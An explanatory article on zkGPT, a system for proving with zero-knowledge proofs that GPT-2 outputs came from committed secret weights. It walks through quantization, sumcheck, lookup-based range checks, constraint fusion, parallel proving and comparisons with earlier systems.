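# zkGPT: zero-knowledge proofs of GPT-2 inference

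## What a zero-knowledge proof of inference is

zkGPT is a cryptographic system that lets a company prove that an output came from one particular language model while the model's weights stay secret. (Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what a model computes.) The problem behind it is one of trust in rented software. Most people use large language models on somebody else's servers: they send text, text comes back, and they see neither the weights nor the computation in between. A big model costs more to run than a small one, so a provider who sells access to the big one can save money by quietly answering with the small one. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, point to forum posts by users who thought that GPT-4 had got worse and suspected OpenAI of running a smaller model. The posts are evidence of suspicion and nothing more, but those users had no means of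 settling the question. Publishing the weights would settle it, and providers treat weights as trade secrets. As *NanoZK* (2026), the description of a later proof system, notes, customers simply trust that the advertised model ran.

Seven researchers at the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology wrote the paper. Wenjie Qu and Yijun Sun contributed equally, and Jiaheng Zhang is the corresponding author. The paper appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and at the 34th USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle that August.

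zkGPT uses the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as its test case. Each token (a word or a piece of one) enters the model as a list of 768 numbers, so the model's "width" is 768. The lists then pass through 12 transformer blocks in a row. In each block, an attention step mixes information between tokens, using 12 "heads" that work in parallel, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Most of this computation is matrix multiplication. The weight matrices of one block hold about 7.1 million numbers, so the 12 blocks hold about 85 million. One forward pass (one run of an input through all the layers) takes more than 100 million multiplications.

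### The statement and the order of events

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. A proof of inference shows that *y* is the model's output on the public input *X*, using the weights *W* that the provider committed to. A commitment is a short value that fixes secret data without revealing it. In symbols, the provider knows some *W* that matches the published commitment and satisfies $C(W, X) = y$, where *C* is the public list of operations that make up the GPT-2 architecture. Only the provider knows the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this verifiable inference and distinguishes it from proofs that a provider trained a model in a declared way or measured its accuracy honestly. In zkGPT, *X* is the matrix of numbers that goes into the first block and *y* is the matrix that comes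 out at the end, so neither is the text itself.

The provider acts as the prover and the user, or an auditor, as the verifier. Cryptographers ask for three properties:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover always convinces the verifier.
- *Soundness*: a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability, whatever the prover tries.
- *Zero knowledge*: the proof reveals nothing about the secret data beyond the truth of the statement.

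The probability in the soundness condition comes from the verifier's random choices. Much of zkGPT is based on Thaler's (2013) *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, whose implementation kept this probability below $2^{-45}$. When a proof relies on commitments, soundness is slightly weaker because it holds only against provers who lack the computing power to break the underlying cryptography. Such a proof is called an "argument", and zkGPT is one.

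The zkGPT paper covers zero knowledge in less detail than completeness and soundness. Qu and colleagues prove those two properties in an appendix, but for zero knowledge they say only that one can add it with masking polynomials, as an earlier system did. These are random polynomials that the prover mixes into its messages. The method is standard, but a deployed system would need it because the unmasked messages are computed from the secret weights. *Sable* (2026), which describes a later proof system built on similar foundations, reports that proofs without zero knowledge that reopen the committed weights would leak a closed model after about 20,000 proofs. That number is specific to Sable's construction, and zkGPT's would differ.

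A zkGPT proof goes like this:

1. Before any query arrives, the provider commits to *W*. It does this once, and every later proof for every user refers to the same commitment.
2. A user sends *X*. The provider runs the model, gets *y*, and keeps a record of the run: the result of every rounding step, and every value that the proof will have to look up in a table.
3. The provider commits to this record and sends *y*.
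4. The verifier sends random numbers as challenges. The provider's replies hang together only if *W*, *X*, *y* and the record all fit.
5. The replies leave a claim about the value of one polynomial at one random point. The provider opens its commitments at that point, and the verifier accepts or rejects.

The protocol is sound only if step 3 comes before step 4, because a provider who knew the challenges in advance could make up a false record that passes them.

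### Arithmetic in a finite field

The proof does its arithmetic in a finite field, which consists of the integers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime and every result wraps around at *p*. In zkGPT, *p* is about 254 bits long. Floating-point arithmetic would not work because it rounds results, and the checks below depend on equations that hold exactly. A finite field also makes it easy to bound the chance that cheating goes undetected. A polynomial of degree *d* that is not zero everywhere has at most *d* roots, so if the verifier picks one of the *p* values at random, the chance of hitting a root is at most *d/p*.

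GPT-2's weights are decimals, however, so the provider must first turn them into integers. This is quantization. zkGPT writes each real number as $x = S(q - z)$, where *q* is an integer between 0 and 65,536 (16 bits), *S* is a scale shared by a whole layer or matrix, and *z* is an offset that leaves room for negative numbers. Leave *z* aside, and take *x* = 1.23 and *y* = 4.56, both with scale 0.01. The integers are 123 and 456 and their product is 56,088, at scale 0.0001. To store the result at a scale of 0.1, the provider multiplies by 0.0001/0.1, gets 56.088 and rounds to 56, which stands for 5.6. The true product is 5.6088. In general

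$$q_z = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{S_x S_y}{S_z}\, q_x q_y\right),$$

and zkGPT replaces the fraction of scales by a nearby fraction of two integers. Without this rescaling the numbers would grow by up to 16 bits with every multiplication, and a product of sixteen factors could already overflow a 254-bit prime.

The proof therefore applies to a rounded copy of GPT-2, which predicts text almost as well as the original. Qu and colleagues measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text, on three standard collections. Rounding raised it by at most 0.4 (for example, from 29.3 to 29.5 on WikiText-2).

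Rounding is hard to express in field arithmetic. Division in a field doesn't produce fractions that could be rounded. Modulo 11, for example, seven divided by two is 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves remainder 7, whereas ordinary division gives 3.5, which rounds to 4. Polynomial equations also can't directly express comparisons such as "smaller than", square roots or exponentials. GPT-2 needs all of these operations. Its attention step uses softmax, which takes exponentials and divides by their sum, and its normalization layers divide by a square root. In zkGPT, the provider supplies the results of such operations as "advice", which the proof checks instead of recomputing.

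### Checking a matrix product at one point

The multiplications are the easier part, thanks to a protocol that Thaler published in 2013. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Number the rows 0 and 1, and the columns likewise, so that one bit names a row and one bit a column. The multilinear extension of *A* is the unique polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that agrees with *A* on all four pairs of bits:

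$$\tilde A(x,y) = 1(1-x)(1-y) + 2(1-x)y + 3x(1-y) + 4xy = 1 + 2x + y.$$

The same method gives $\tilde B(x,y) = 5 + 2x + y$ and $\tilde C(x,y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy$. A larger matrix needs one variable for each bit of its row and column indices, so 1,024 rows take ten row variables.

These polynomials also have values where the matrices have no entries. At row point 2 and column point 3, $\tilde C(2,3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100$. The factors give the same number, because the rule for multiplying matrices carries over to the extensions:

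$$\tilde C(x,y) = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}} \tilde A(x,c)\,\tilde B(c,y).$$

The two sides agree whenever *x* and *y* are bits, because the equation is then the row-times-column rule. Both sides have degree at most one in *x* and in *y*, and only one such polynomial fits the values at the four pairs of bits, so the two sides agree everywhere. At (2, 3) the right side is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

Suppose the prover changes the 50 in *C* to 51. That adds *xy* to the extension, so *C*'s side now gives 106 and the two sides no longer match. They would still match only at points where *xy* = 0, and a verifier who picks *x* and *y* at random from the field has about a 2/*p* chance of picking such a point. For *n* × *n* matrices, Thaler shows that the chance of missing a false product is at most $2\log_2 n / p$, even if only one entry in a million is wrong. With *n* = 1,024 and the 61-bit prime from his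 experiments, that is less than one in $10^{17}$.

The verifier still has to trust the sum on the right, which for a large matrix has many terms. Here sumcheck comes in, a protocol that reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one random point of a polynomial. In the example the sum runs over one bit, so one round is enough. Replace the bit *c* by a variable *t*:

$$g(t) = \tilde A(2,t)\,\tilde B(t,3) = (5+t)(8+2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t^2.$$

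The prover sends *g*, and the verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. To check that *g* itself is right, the verifier picks a random *t*, say 4. The polynomial gives *g*(4) = 144, and the matrices give $\tilde A(2,4)\,\tilde B(4,3) = 9 \times 16 = 144$. A prover defending the false 106 would have to send a different quadratic, such as 43 + 18*t* + 2*t*², whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 106. At *t* = 4 it gives 147, so the verifier rejects it. Two different quadratics agree on at most two points, so a wrong quadratic passes this check with probability at most 2/*p*.

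When the sum runs over several bits, the protocol takes one round per bit. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the value carried over from the previous round, then sets that variable to a random number. For matrices with 1,024 columns, the verifier goes through ten rounds instead of adding 1,024 terms.

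Proving a matrix product takes little more work than computing it. Schoolbook multiplication of two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and the prover adds about *n*². In Thaler's test, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds, and the extra work for the proof took 0.03 seconds. The messages exchanged total 264 bytes, not counting the matrices, according to his slides for Georgetown University's *Lecture 5*. The protocol also helps with neural networks because it turns a claim about a product into a claim about each factor. If a factor is itself the product of an earlier step, the verifier can continue with the claim about that factor without seeing the intermediate matrix.

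### From one product to a whole model

GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, extends this to any computation built from additions and multiplications. The prover and verifier write the computation as a layered circuit. The verifier starts with a claim about the multilinear extension of the output layer at a random point, and sumcheck reduces it to a claim about the layer before. They repeat this until they reach the input, without the verifier seeing any of the layers in between. In the classic version, each gate reads only from the layer just before it. This is inefficient for neural networks, because extra gates would have to carry the last block's weights through every earlier layer. zkGPT uses a variant that also lets gates read directly from the input layer, taken from zkCNN, an earlier proof system for image-recognition networks. Thaler's protocol proves the matrix products,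 and GKR covers the remaining additions and multiplications.

For everything else, zkGPT relies on a lookup argument, a proof that every value in a secret list occurs in a public table. Its main use is the range check, which shows that a secret number lies between two bounds. *Unlocking the Lookup Singularity with Lasso*, by Setty, Thaler and Wahby, gives the example of showing that a number is below $2^{128}$. Without a table, the prover must commit to the number's 128 binary digits and prove at least 129 equations about them. With a table of all the allowed numbers, one lookup is enough. That table is too large to write down, but Lasso, the lookup argument that Setty and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not need the full table if it can be split into small ones. For instance, a 32-bit number consists of two 16-bit halves, so two lookups in tables of 65,536 entries can replace one lookup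 in a table of four billion. zkGPT has one table for range checks, whose bounds can exceed $2^{32}$, and a much smaller one that lists values of the exponential function.

At the end of each of these protocols, the verifier needs the value of some extension at a random point, but the underlying weights, rounding results and lookup values are secret. With a polynomial commitment, the prover commits to a polynomial in advance and can later reveal its value at any point the verifier names, along with a proof that the value is right. zkGPT uses the scheme from Hyrax, a 2018 proof system described by Wahby, Tzialla and colleagues in *Doubly-efficient zkSNARKs without trusted setup*. The prover arranges *N* secret numbers in a square of √*N* rows and commits to each row, so the proof size and the verifier's work grow with √*N*, which is about 9,200 for 85 million weights. Hyrax needs no trusted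 setup, which matters to an outsider because some rival schemes require a setup ceremony, and anyone who keeps its secret values can forge proofs. The commitments also hide their contents, according to *Hyrax polynomial commitment scheme*, a technical note on the construction. They don't hide the sumcheck messages, which still need masks.

So far, the verifier has had to send a random challenge in every round. With the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover instead computes each challenge itself by applying a cryptographic hash function to the messages so far. The hash value is as unpredictable as a random number, so the prover cannot steer the challenge by changing earlier messages. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes combining an interactive proof, a polynomial commitment and this transformation as a general recipe for short proofs that anyone can check.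 In zkGPT, the transformation turns the exchange into one file that a user or an auditor can download and verify without contacting the provider again.

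## How zkGPT proves each layer of the model

### Matrix products

Before sumcheck starts on a product *AB*, the prover substitutes the verifier's random row point into *A* and the random column point into *B*. In the 2 × 2 example, this gave the values 5 and 6 for *A* and 8 and 10 for *B*. For GPT-2's weight matrices, the prover fills tables of 768 or 3,072 such values, each a weighted sum over a whole row or column. Qu and colleagues found that filling these tables takes most of the prover's time in Thaler's protocol.

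The second matrix of the feed-forward step, for example, has 3,072 rows and 768 columns. Sumcheck numbers rows and columns by bits, so the prover pads the matrix with zeros to 4,096 by 1,024. The usual method then removes the column bits one at a time. For each pair of entries whose column numbers differ only in bit *i*, the prover replaces the pair with $(1-r_i)$ times the first plus $r_i$ times the second, where $r_i$ is the random number for that bit. Each pair takes two multiplications and one addition, so the whole matrix takes about 8.4 million multiplications and 4.2 million additions in the field.

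zkGPT computes the weighted sums directly. The weight of an entry is a product with one factor per bit of its column number: $r_i$ if the bit is 1 and $1-r_i$ if it is 0. The prover can therefore cut the ten-bit column number into a left half *L* and a right half *R* of five bits each, and the weight splits into $u_L v_R$:

$$\tilde B(c, r) = \sum_{L} u_L \Big( \sum_{R} v_R\, B(c, LR) \Big).$$

The columns now form 32 groups of 32. Each entry needs one multiplication inside the brackets, and each group needs one more for its total, so grouping roughly halves the multiplications. The prover also skips the padding, which makes up 44% of the enlarged matrix. Quantization then removes nearly all the remaining multiplications. Every entry is an integer between 0 and 65,536, and there are only 32 different values of $v_R$, so the prover can compute the multiples $v_R, 2v_R, 3v_R$ and so on in advance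 by repeated addition, then look up each product.

Building the list takes about 2.1 million additions and summing the entries takes another 2.4 million, for a total of 4.5 million, not counting roughly 100,000 multiplications by $u_L$. If one multiplication takes as long as five additions, the new method should be 10.2 times faster. The measured speedup was 6.5 times, with the time for all of GPT-2's weight matrices falling from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds on a single processor thread. Memory access probably explains part of the gap, since the list of multiples alone fills about 67 megabytes.

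### Advice for division, roots and exponentials

Some earlier proof systems rebuilt divisions, square roots and exponentials from additions and multiplications, for instance by working on binary digits. One of them, Mystique, needed thousands of relations to prove divisions and exponentials, according to Qu and colleagues. zkGPT instead has the prover commit to the results as advice, which Peng and colleagues call the "result-as-witness" approach. *zkComposer* (2026), which describes a later proof system, presents advice combined with lookups as the typical way to handle non-linear functions.

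The check must rule out every wrong value. As *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) points out, a dishonest prover can choose any value that no constraint ties down. For division, take

$$z = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{C_1 x}{C_2 y}\right),$$

where $C_1/C_2$ is the fraction of integers that replaces the scales and *y* is positive. Rounding to the nearest integer means that the exact quotient lies between $z - \tfrac12$ and $z + \tfrac12$. Multiplying through by $2C_2y$ removes all the fractions:

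$$C_2\,y\,(2z-1) \;\le\; 2C_1x \;<\; C_2\,y\,(2z+1).$$

With $C_1 = 3$, $C_2 = 2$, *x* = 50 and *y* = 7, the quotient is 150/14, or about 10.7, so the prover supplies *z* = 11. This value passes because the middle term, 300, is between the lower bound of 14 × 21 = 294 and the upper bound of 14 × 23 = 322. If the prover supplied *z* = 10, the check would fail because the upper bound would be 14 × 21 = 294, which is less than 300.

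Lasso performs this comparison as a range check on the distances to the two bounds. For *z* = 11, the distances are 300 − 294 = 6 and 321 − 300 = 21, and both are in a table of the integers from 0 up to some limit. For *z* = 10, the second distance is 293 − 300 = −7. In the field, −7 is *p* − 7, which is about 254 bits long and far outside the table. Rescaling after a matrix product uses the same relation with *y* = 1.

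Square roots work the same way. If $z = \mathrm{round}(\sqrt{x})$, then $\sqrt x$ lies between $z-\tfrac12$ and $z+\tfrac12$. Doubling and squaring gives

$$(2z-1)^2 \;\le\; 4x \;<\; (2z+1)^2.$$

For *x* = 30, the root is about 5.48 and the correct answer is 5, since 81 ≤ 120 < 121. The value 6 fails because its lower bound, 121, exceeds 120 by 1.

No such inequality exists for exponentials, so zkGPT uses a table that pairs each integer input with its rounded exponential. The prover shows with one lookup that its input and output form a pair in the table. The inputs have 16 bits, so the table is small enough for Lasso to handle without splitting it.

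### Softmax and attention

In GPT-2, each token attends to itself and to the tokens before it. Every attention head computes a score for each such pair of tokens, softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors. zkGPT proves this in four steps:

1. A matrix product gives the raw scores. The prover rescales them and divides them by a fixed square root, the usual normalization in attention, and rounds once for both.
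2. The prover subtracts each score from the largest one in its row. This leaves softmax unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the row by the same factor. It also turns each score into a distance *t* of zero or more, which can serve as a table index.
3. One lookup per pair of tokens gives $e_j$, the rounded exponential of minus the distance.
4. The prover multiplies the exponentials by the value vectors, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

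$$P = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{S_V \sum_j e_j V_j}{S_P \sum_j e_j}\right).$$

The proof checks the final average with the division relation, using $\sum_j e_j$ as part of the divisor, so the softmax weights never appear as rounded numbers.

A single table works because the scores have only 16 bits. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on a system for proving that a provider trained a language model correctly, instead splits the shifted score into digits. Since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, a few small tables can then cover a much wider range.

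### z-GeLU

Between the two matrices of the feed-forward step, GPT-2 applies a function called GeLU to 3,072 numbers per token. It is defined as $\mathrm{GeLU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most *x*. For large positive *x* the result is almost *x*, and for large negative *x* it is almost 0. A simpler function, ReLU, returns exactly *x* for positive inputs and exactly 0 for negative ones, so the two differ noticeably only near zero. The difference is

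$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{GeLU}(x) = |x|\,\big(1-\Phi(|x|)\big),$$

which is 0.159 at *x* = 1, 0.046 at *x* = 2 and about 0.0001 at *x* = 4. It has the same value at *x* and −*x*, so one approximation in |*x*| covers both sides. zkGPT uses a cubic polynomial up to a threshold and nothing beyond it:

$$\text{z-GeLU}(x) = \frac{x+|x|}{2} - s\,|x|\,\big(a x^2 + b|x| + c\big),$$

where *s* is 1 below the threshold and 0 from the threshold on. The first term is ReLU. Qu and colleagues chose *a*, *b*, *c* and the threshold to make the largest error as small as possible.

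The bit *s* is advice too. In the longer version of their paper, Qu and colleagues give a general check for comparisons. Write *u* for the integer that represents |*x*| and *T* for the one that represents the threshold. The check then amounts to

$$s(s-1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s\,(T-1-u) + (1-s)(u-T) \ge 0.$$

The equation forces *s* to be 0 or 1. The inequality, another range check, fails if *s* is the wrong one of the two.

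The closest alternative is i-GeLU, which *I-BERT* (2021) introduced for running language models entirely in integer arithmetic. It also uses a polynomial, but it needs a sign function and a clipping step, which both add comparisons to a proof. z-GeLU is also more accurate. Between −4 and 4, its L2 distance from GeLU, a measure of average error, is 0.0054, compared with 0.0082 for i-GeLU. Its largest error is 0.012, compared with 0.018 for i-GeLU.

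Other systems avoid the polynomial by looking GeLU up in a table. *zkLLMPoT* uses a public table that pairs quantized inputs with outputs, and *NanoZK* uses 16-bit lookup tables in its feed-forward circuits. Such a table has no approximation error beyond rounding, but it works for only one combination of input and output scales. z-GeLU works with any scale and shares the range-check table with the other layers.

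Qu and colleagues did not measure how much z-GeLU alone affects the model's predictions. The small rise in perplexity on WikiText-2 reflects the quantization as a whole. So do the rises from 41.3 to 41.7 on the Penn Treebank and from 48.4 to 48.7 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a long context.

### Constraint fusion

Each rounding step requires a range check, and range checks are the most computationally demanding part of a zkGPT proof. The number of checks depends on how the computation is written. General-purpose compilers translate a model piece by piece, which can produce many checks. One such compiler, zkml, inserts range checks wherever an operation needs them, plus a separate one before every activation lookup, according to *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*. Constraint fusion removes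 the rounding between two neighbouring steps, so the prover rounds only once, at the end. zkCNN had already done this for one case, the rescaling after a convolution and the ReLU that follows. Qu and colleagues worked out rules for the general case.

Layer normalization is a good example. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Computed step by step, the standard deviation takes three roundings: one for the mean, one for the variance and one for the square root. To merge them, write the standard deviation of *n* integers in full, with $\Sigma x$ for their sum:

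$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\left(x_i - \frac{\Sigma x}{n}\right)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (n x_i - \Sigma x)^2}{n^3}}.$$

The numerator on the right contains only integers. If *q* is σ rounded to the nearest integer, the square-root relation gives

$$n^3(2q-1)^2 \;\le\; 4\sum_i (n x_i - \Sigma x)^2 \;<\; n^3(2q+1)^2,$$

which is a single range check. For the four numbers 1, 3, 5 and 11, the sum is 20 and the terms $n x_i - \Sigma x$ are −16, −8, 0 and 24. Their squares add up to 896, so the middle term is 3,584. With *q* = 4, the bounds are 64 × 49 = 3,136 and 64 × 81 = 5,184, and the check passes. The exact standard deviation is √14, or about 3.74.

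The inequality in the zkGPT paper is missing the factor 4 in the middle and a factor *n*² in each bound. For these four numbers, it holds for 7 but not for 4. This looks like a mistake in the write-up, because the paper's separate formulas for the mean, the variance and the root give 4.

Whether a merge pays depends on the operations involved. Two steps that contain divisions or square roots are always worth merging. A range check disappears, and the circuit needs at most a few extra squarings. For example, if a rounded root $\sqrt x$ is the divisor in the next step, $z = \mathrm{round}\big(Cy/(D\sqrt x)\big)$, then for positive numbers squaring removes the root:

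$$D^2x\,(2z-1)^2 \;\le\; 4C^2y^2 \;<\; D^2x\,(2z+1)^2.$$

For two rounded divisions, the longer version of the paper proves that the merged check needs no more additions and multiplications than the two separate checks combined. Merging a step that only adds and multiplies into its neighbour removes no rounding, but it can bring two rounding steps next to each other. zkGPT therefore merges neighbours one at a time until no further merge helps, and the order does not affect the result.

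Exponentials are the one operation that zkGPT never merges with another step. The prover looks them up in a table, and a table index must be an integer, so the step before an exponential must end by rounding. Merging an exponential with the step after it would build that step's scale into the table, so different layers could no longer share one table and the prover would have to commit to more data. Merging can also make a table impossibly large. If one lookup covered both the search for the largest score and the exponential, its input would be a whole row of scores. For 32 tokens with 16-bit scores, that table would have $2^{512}$ entries.

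Fewer roundings also mean less rounding error. For example, multiplying 8 by 0.3 and then by 10 gives 20 if each result is rounded to an integer, but 24, the exact answer, if only the final result is rounded. Let *p* be the exact result of two steps. The merged version returns the integer nearest to *p*, so the unmerged version, which also returns an integer, can't be closer. Qu and colleagues conclude that fusion never increases the numerical error of quantization. Their argument covers only the merged step's output. Errors from different layers can later cancel or reinforce each other, so fusion doesn't guarantee that the model's final output moves closer to that of the original.

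For an input of 32 tokens, the number of roundings per layer changes as follows:

| Layer | Before fusion | After fusion |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 196,608 | 98,304 |
| Attention | 43,584 | 30,912 |
| Normalization | about 49,200 | 24,608 |

Fusion reduces GeLU's roundings from two per number to one. In attention, it removes two of the three roundings for each pair of tokens, but the 24,576 roundings of the output remain, so attention's total falls by only 29%. In normalization, zkGPT could also merge the standard deviation with the final output, but it doesn't because this would save just 32 of the 24,608 roundings and complicate the check for every output number. Over all 12 blocks, with two normalization layers in each, the total number of roundings drops from about 4.1 million to 2.1 million.

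These counts treat all range checks as equal, although merged checks cover wider intervals. The two bounds for the standard deviation are $8qn^3$ apart. With *n* = 768 and the largest 16-bit *q*, this gap is about $2^{48}$, compared with $2^{19}$ for a plain square root. Lasso can still handle such an interval by splitting each number into three 16-bit pieces.

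## Parallel proving, and how fast zkGPT is

The prover's speed also depends on how well the processor's cores can share the work. Qu and colleagues tested zkGPT on a server with a 16-core Intel Xeon processor, using 32 threads, which are sequences of instructions that a processor can run alongside each other. Without constraint fusion or circuit squeeze, going from one thread to 32 cut the time for a GPT-2 proof from 319.6 to 52.3 seconds, a speedup of about six times on 16 cores.

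### Why threads wait for each other

In GKR, each layer's sumcheck starts from the claim that the previous sumcheck produced, and with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, its challenges depend on all earlier messages. The prover must therefore finish one layer before starting the next, so threads can only share the work within a layer.

Suppose sumcheck runs over a table of 65,536 entries, which halves in each of 16 rounds. In the first round, each of the 32 threads processes 2,048 entries. By the twelfth, each has one, and after that some have none. The threads also wait at the end of every round while the prover adds up their partial results and hashes the new polynomial to get the next challenge. A neural network's circuit consists of many fairly small layers, so this happens repeatedly. Qu and colleagues measured the running time and found that synchronization took up a large share of it.

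### Circuit squeeze

Circuit squeeze turns many small layers into a few large ones. Suppose one step of the model computes *b* from *a*, and the next computes *c* from *b*. An ordinary GKR circuit has to compute *b* in an earlier layer than *c*. In zkGPT, the prover has already committed to *b* as advice, so *b* is available in the input layer. One check uses *a* and *b*, the other uses *b* and *c*, and neither depends on the other's result, so both can go in the same layers. This doesn't make cheating easier, because both checks use the same committed *b*, and a false *b* fails the first one.

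zkGPT does this for every rounding step. If a check starts at layer *i*, its gates move from layer *j* to layer *j* − *i* + 1, so a check that occupied layers 7 to 9 moves to layers 1 to 3. If twelve tables of 65,536 entries merge into one, the new table has about a million entries after padding, and sumcheck needs 20 rounds instead of 192. The idea comes from Plonk, a proof system whose constraints have no order. In another system, committing to all the intermediate results might be an extra expense, but zkGPT needs those commitments anyway.

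The matrix products need separate treatment because Thaler's protocol proves only one product per run. A forward pass through GPT-2's 12 blocks has 336 of them: 48 with weight matrices and 288 inside the attention heads. zkGPT pads the matrices to a common shape and stacks them, with extra bits for the number *i* of the product:

$$C(i,j,k) = \sum_c A(i,j,c)\,B(i,c,k).$$

One sumcheck can then cover the whole stack. The multilinear extension at a random point (*r*, *x*, *y*) is

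$$\tilde C(r,x,y) = \sum_i w_i(r) \sum_c \tilde A(i,x,c)\,\tilde B(i,c,y),$$

where the weight $w_i(r)$ has one factor per bit of *i*, as in the grouping method for single matrices.

The formula in the zkGPT paper leaves out the sum over *i* and puts *r* directly into both factors, which gives the wrong value. For example, for the single-number products 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20, the extension of the results is 6 + 14*r*, which is 34 at *r* = 2. The paper's formula gives (2 + 2*r*)(3 + 2*r*) = 6 × 7 = 42, so an honest prover who followed it would fail the check. With the sum over *i*, the result is −1 × 6 + 2 × 20 = 34. For a stack of 336 products, the correction adds only nine rounds of sumcheck.

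### What each technique saves

Qu and colleagues also ran zkGPT with one of the two techniques switched off. The times are in seconds, for 32 threads:

| Stage | Full zkGPT | Without constraint fusion | Without circuit squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to advice | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Sumchecks for the layers | 5.7 | 6.0 | 20.3 |
| Combining claims about the input | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Lookups | 12.1 | 22.4 | 12.3 |
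| Total | 21.8 | 33.2 | 36.5 |

The two techniques speed up different stages. Constraint fusion reduces the number of roundings, and the lookup time falls almost in proportion. Circuit squeeze makes the layer sumchecks 3.6 times faster and does not affect the lookups. Qu and colleagues give the gain for the layer sumchecks as 1.7, but that is the ratio of the totals. Together, the techniques make the 32-thread prover 2.4 times faster.

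Lookups now take 56% of the time. Even if the sumchecks outside the lookups took no time, a proof would still take about 13 seconds. The total doesn't include the one-off commitment to the weights.

### Comparison with earlier systems

Qu and colleagues compared zkGPT with four other systems. Two of them, by Hao and colleagues (2024) and by Lu and colleagues, use VOLE (vector oblivious linear evaluation). This technique gives the prover and verifier correlated random numbers, and the two then exchange data throughout the proof. ZKML, published at EuroSys 2024, builds on Plonk. The fourth system, zkLLM, runs on a graphics processor (GPU). All the figures are for GPT-2:

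| System | Hardware | Prover time | Verifier time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | as in their own tests | 6,096 s | not given | 6.85 GB |
| ZKML | CPU, 32 threads | 4,026 s | 12.1 s | 7.8 KB |
| Lu and colleagues | CPU, 32 threads | 112.3 s | 31.4 s | 2.24 GB |
| zkLLM | A100 GPU | 15.8 s | 0.54 s | 126 KB |
| zkGPT | 16-core CPU, 32 threads | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 KB |

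Two of the paper's headline figures come from this table, since 6,096/21.8 is about 279 and 4,026/21.8 is about 185. The 279 is less well supported. Hao and colleagues had not released their code, so Qu and colleagues got the 6,096 seconds by adding up published timings for separate parts of the model. The total doesn't correspond to any actual run because, by Qu and colleagues' account, Hao and colleagues' system can't produce a proof for a whole language model.

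The factor of 185 is better supported, because Qu and colleagues ran ZKML's own code with 32 threads. Even on a single thread and without the two techniques, zkGPT was 13 times faster than ZKML. Qu and colleagues attribute this mainly to GKR, which avoids the fast Fourier transforms that Plonk-based systems need. ZKML's proof is about a thirteenth the size of zkGPT's, but checking it takes 35 times as long.

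zkGPT is about five times faster than the system from Lu and colleagues, though part of that advantage depends on the network. The 112.3 seconds for their system include data exchange over a 500-megabit-per-second connection, and sending 2.24 GB at that speed takes about 36 seconds. Without the transfer time, zkGPT would still be about 3.5 times faster. Unlike a zkGPT proof, a VOLE-based proof convinces only the verifier who took part.

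### The case of zkLLM

zkLLM was faster than zkGPT in this test. It is also the older system: Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, reported proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. The proofs were smaller than 200 KB and took one to three seconds to check. Like zkGPT, zkLLM combines sumcheck with the Hyrax commitment scheme. Its two main additions are a lookup argument, tlookup, and a protocol for attention, zkAttn.

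tlookup relies on an identity between sums of fractions. Suppose the secret list is 2, 2, 3 and the public table is 1, 2, 3. The table's entries occur 0, 2 and 1 times in the list, so

$$\frac{1}{X+2}+\frac{1}{X+2}+\frac{1}{X+3} = \frac{0}{X+1}+\frac{2}{X+2}+\frac{1}{X+3}.$$

If the list contained a 7, the left side would have a term 1/(*X* + 7), which nothing on the right could match. The verifier checks the identity at one random value of *X*. The prover can compute each fraction independently, which suits a GPU with thousands of cores. Many earlier lookup arguments involve long sequential computations.

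zkAttn shifts each row of attention scores so that the exponentials add up to 1, which makes a separate division unnecessary. Verifying the shift directly would be hard, so the proof checks the row sums instead. For the exponentials, the prover splits each shifted score into digits, as in zkLLMPoT.

Qu and colleagues argue that zkGPT would probably be faster than zkLLM on equal hardware. They rate their CPU at 10.2 teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second) and the A100 at 312, about 30 times as much. zkGPT took only 38% longer than zkLLM, so on these figures it needed about a twentieth as much computation. They expect such an advantage because zkLLM proves the transformer blocks one after another, uses Thaler's matrix protocol without their faster algorithm, and has nothing like constraint fusion.

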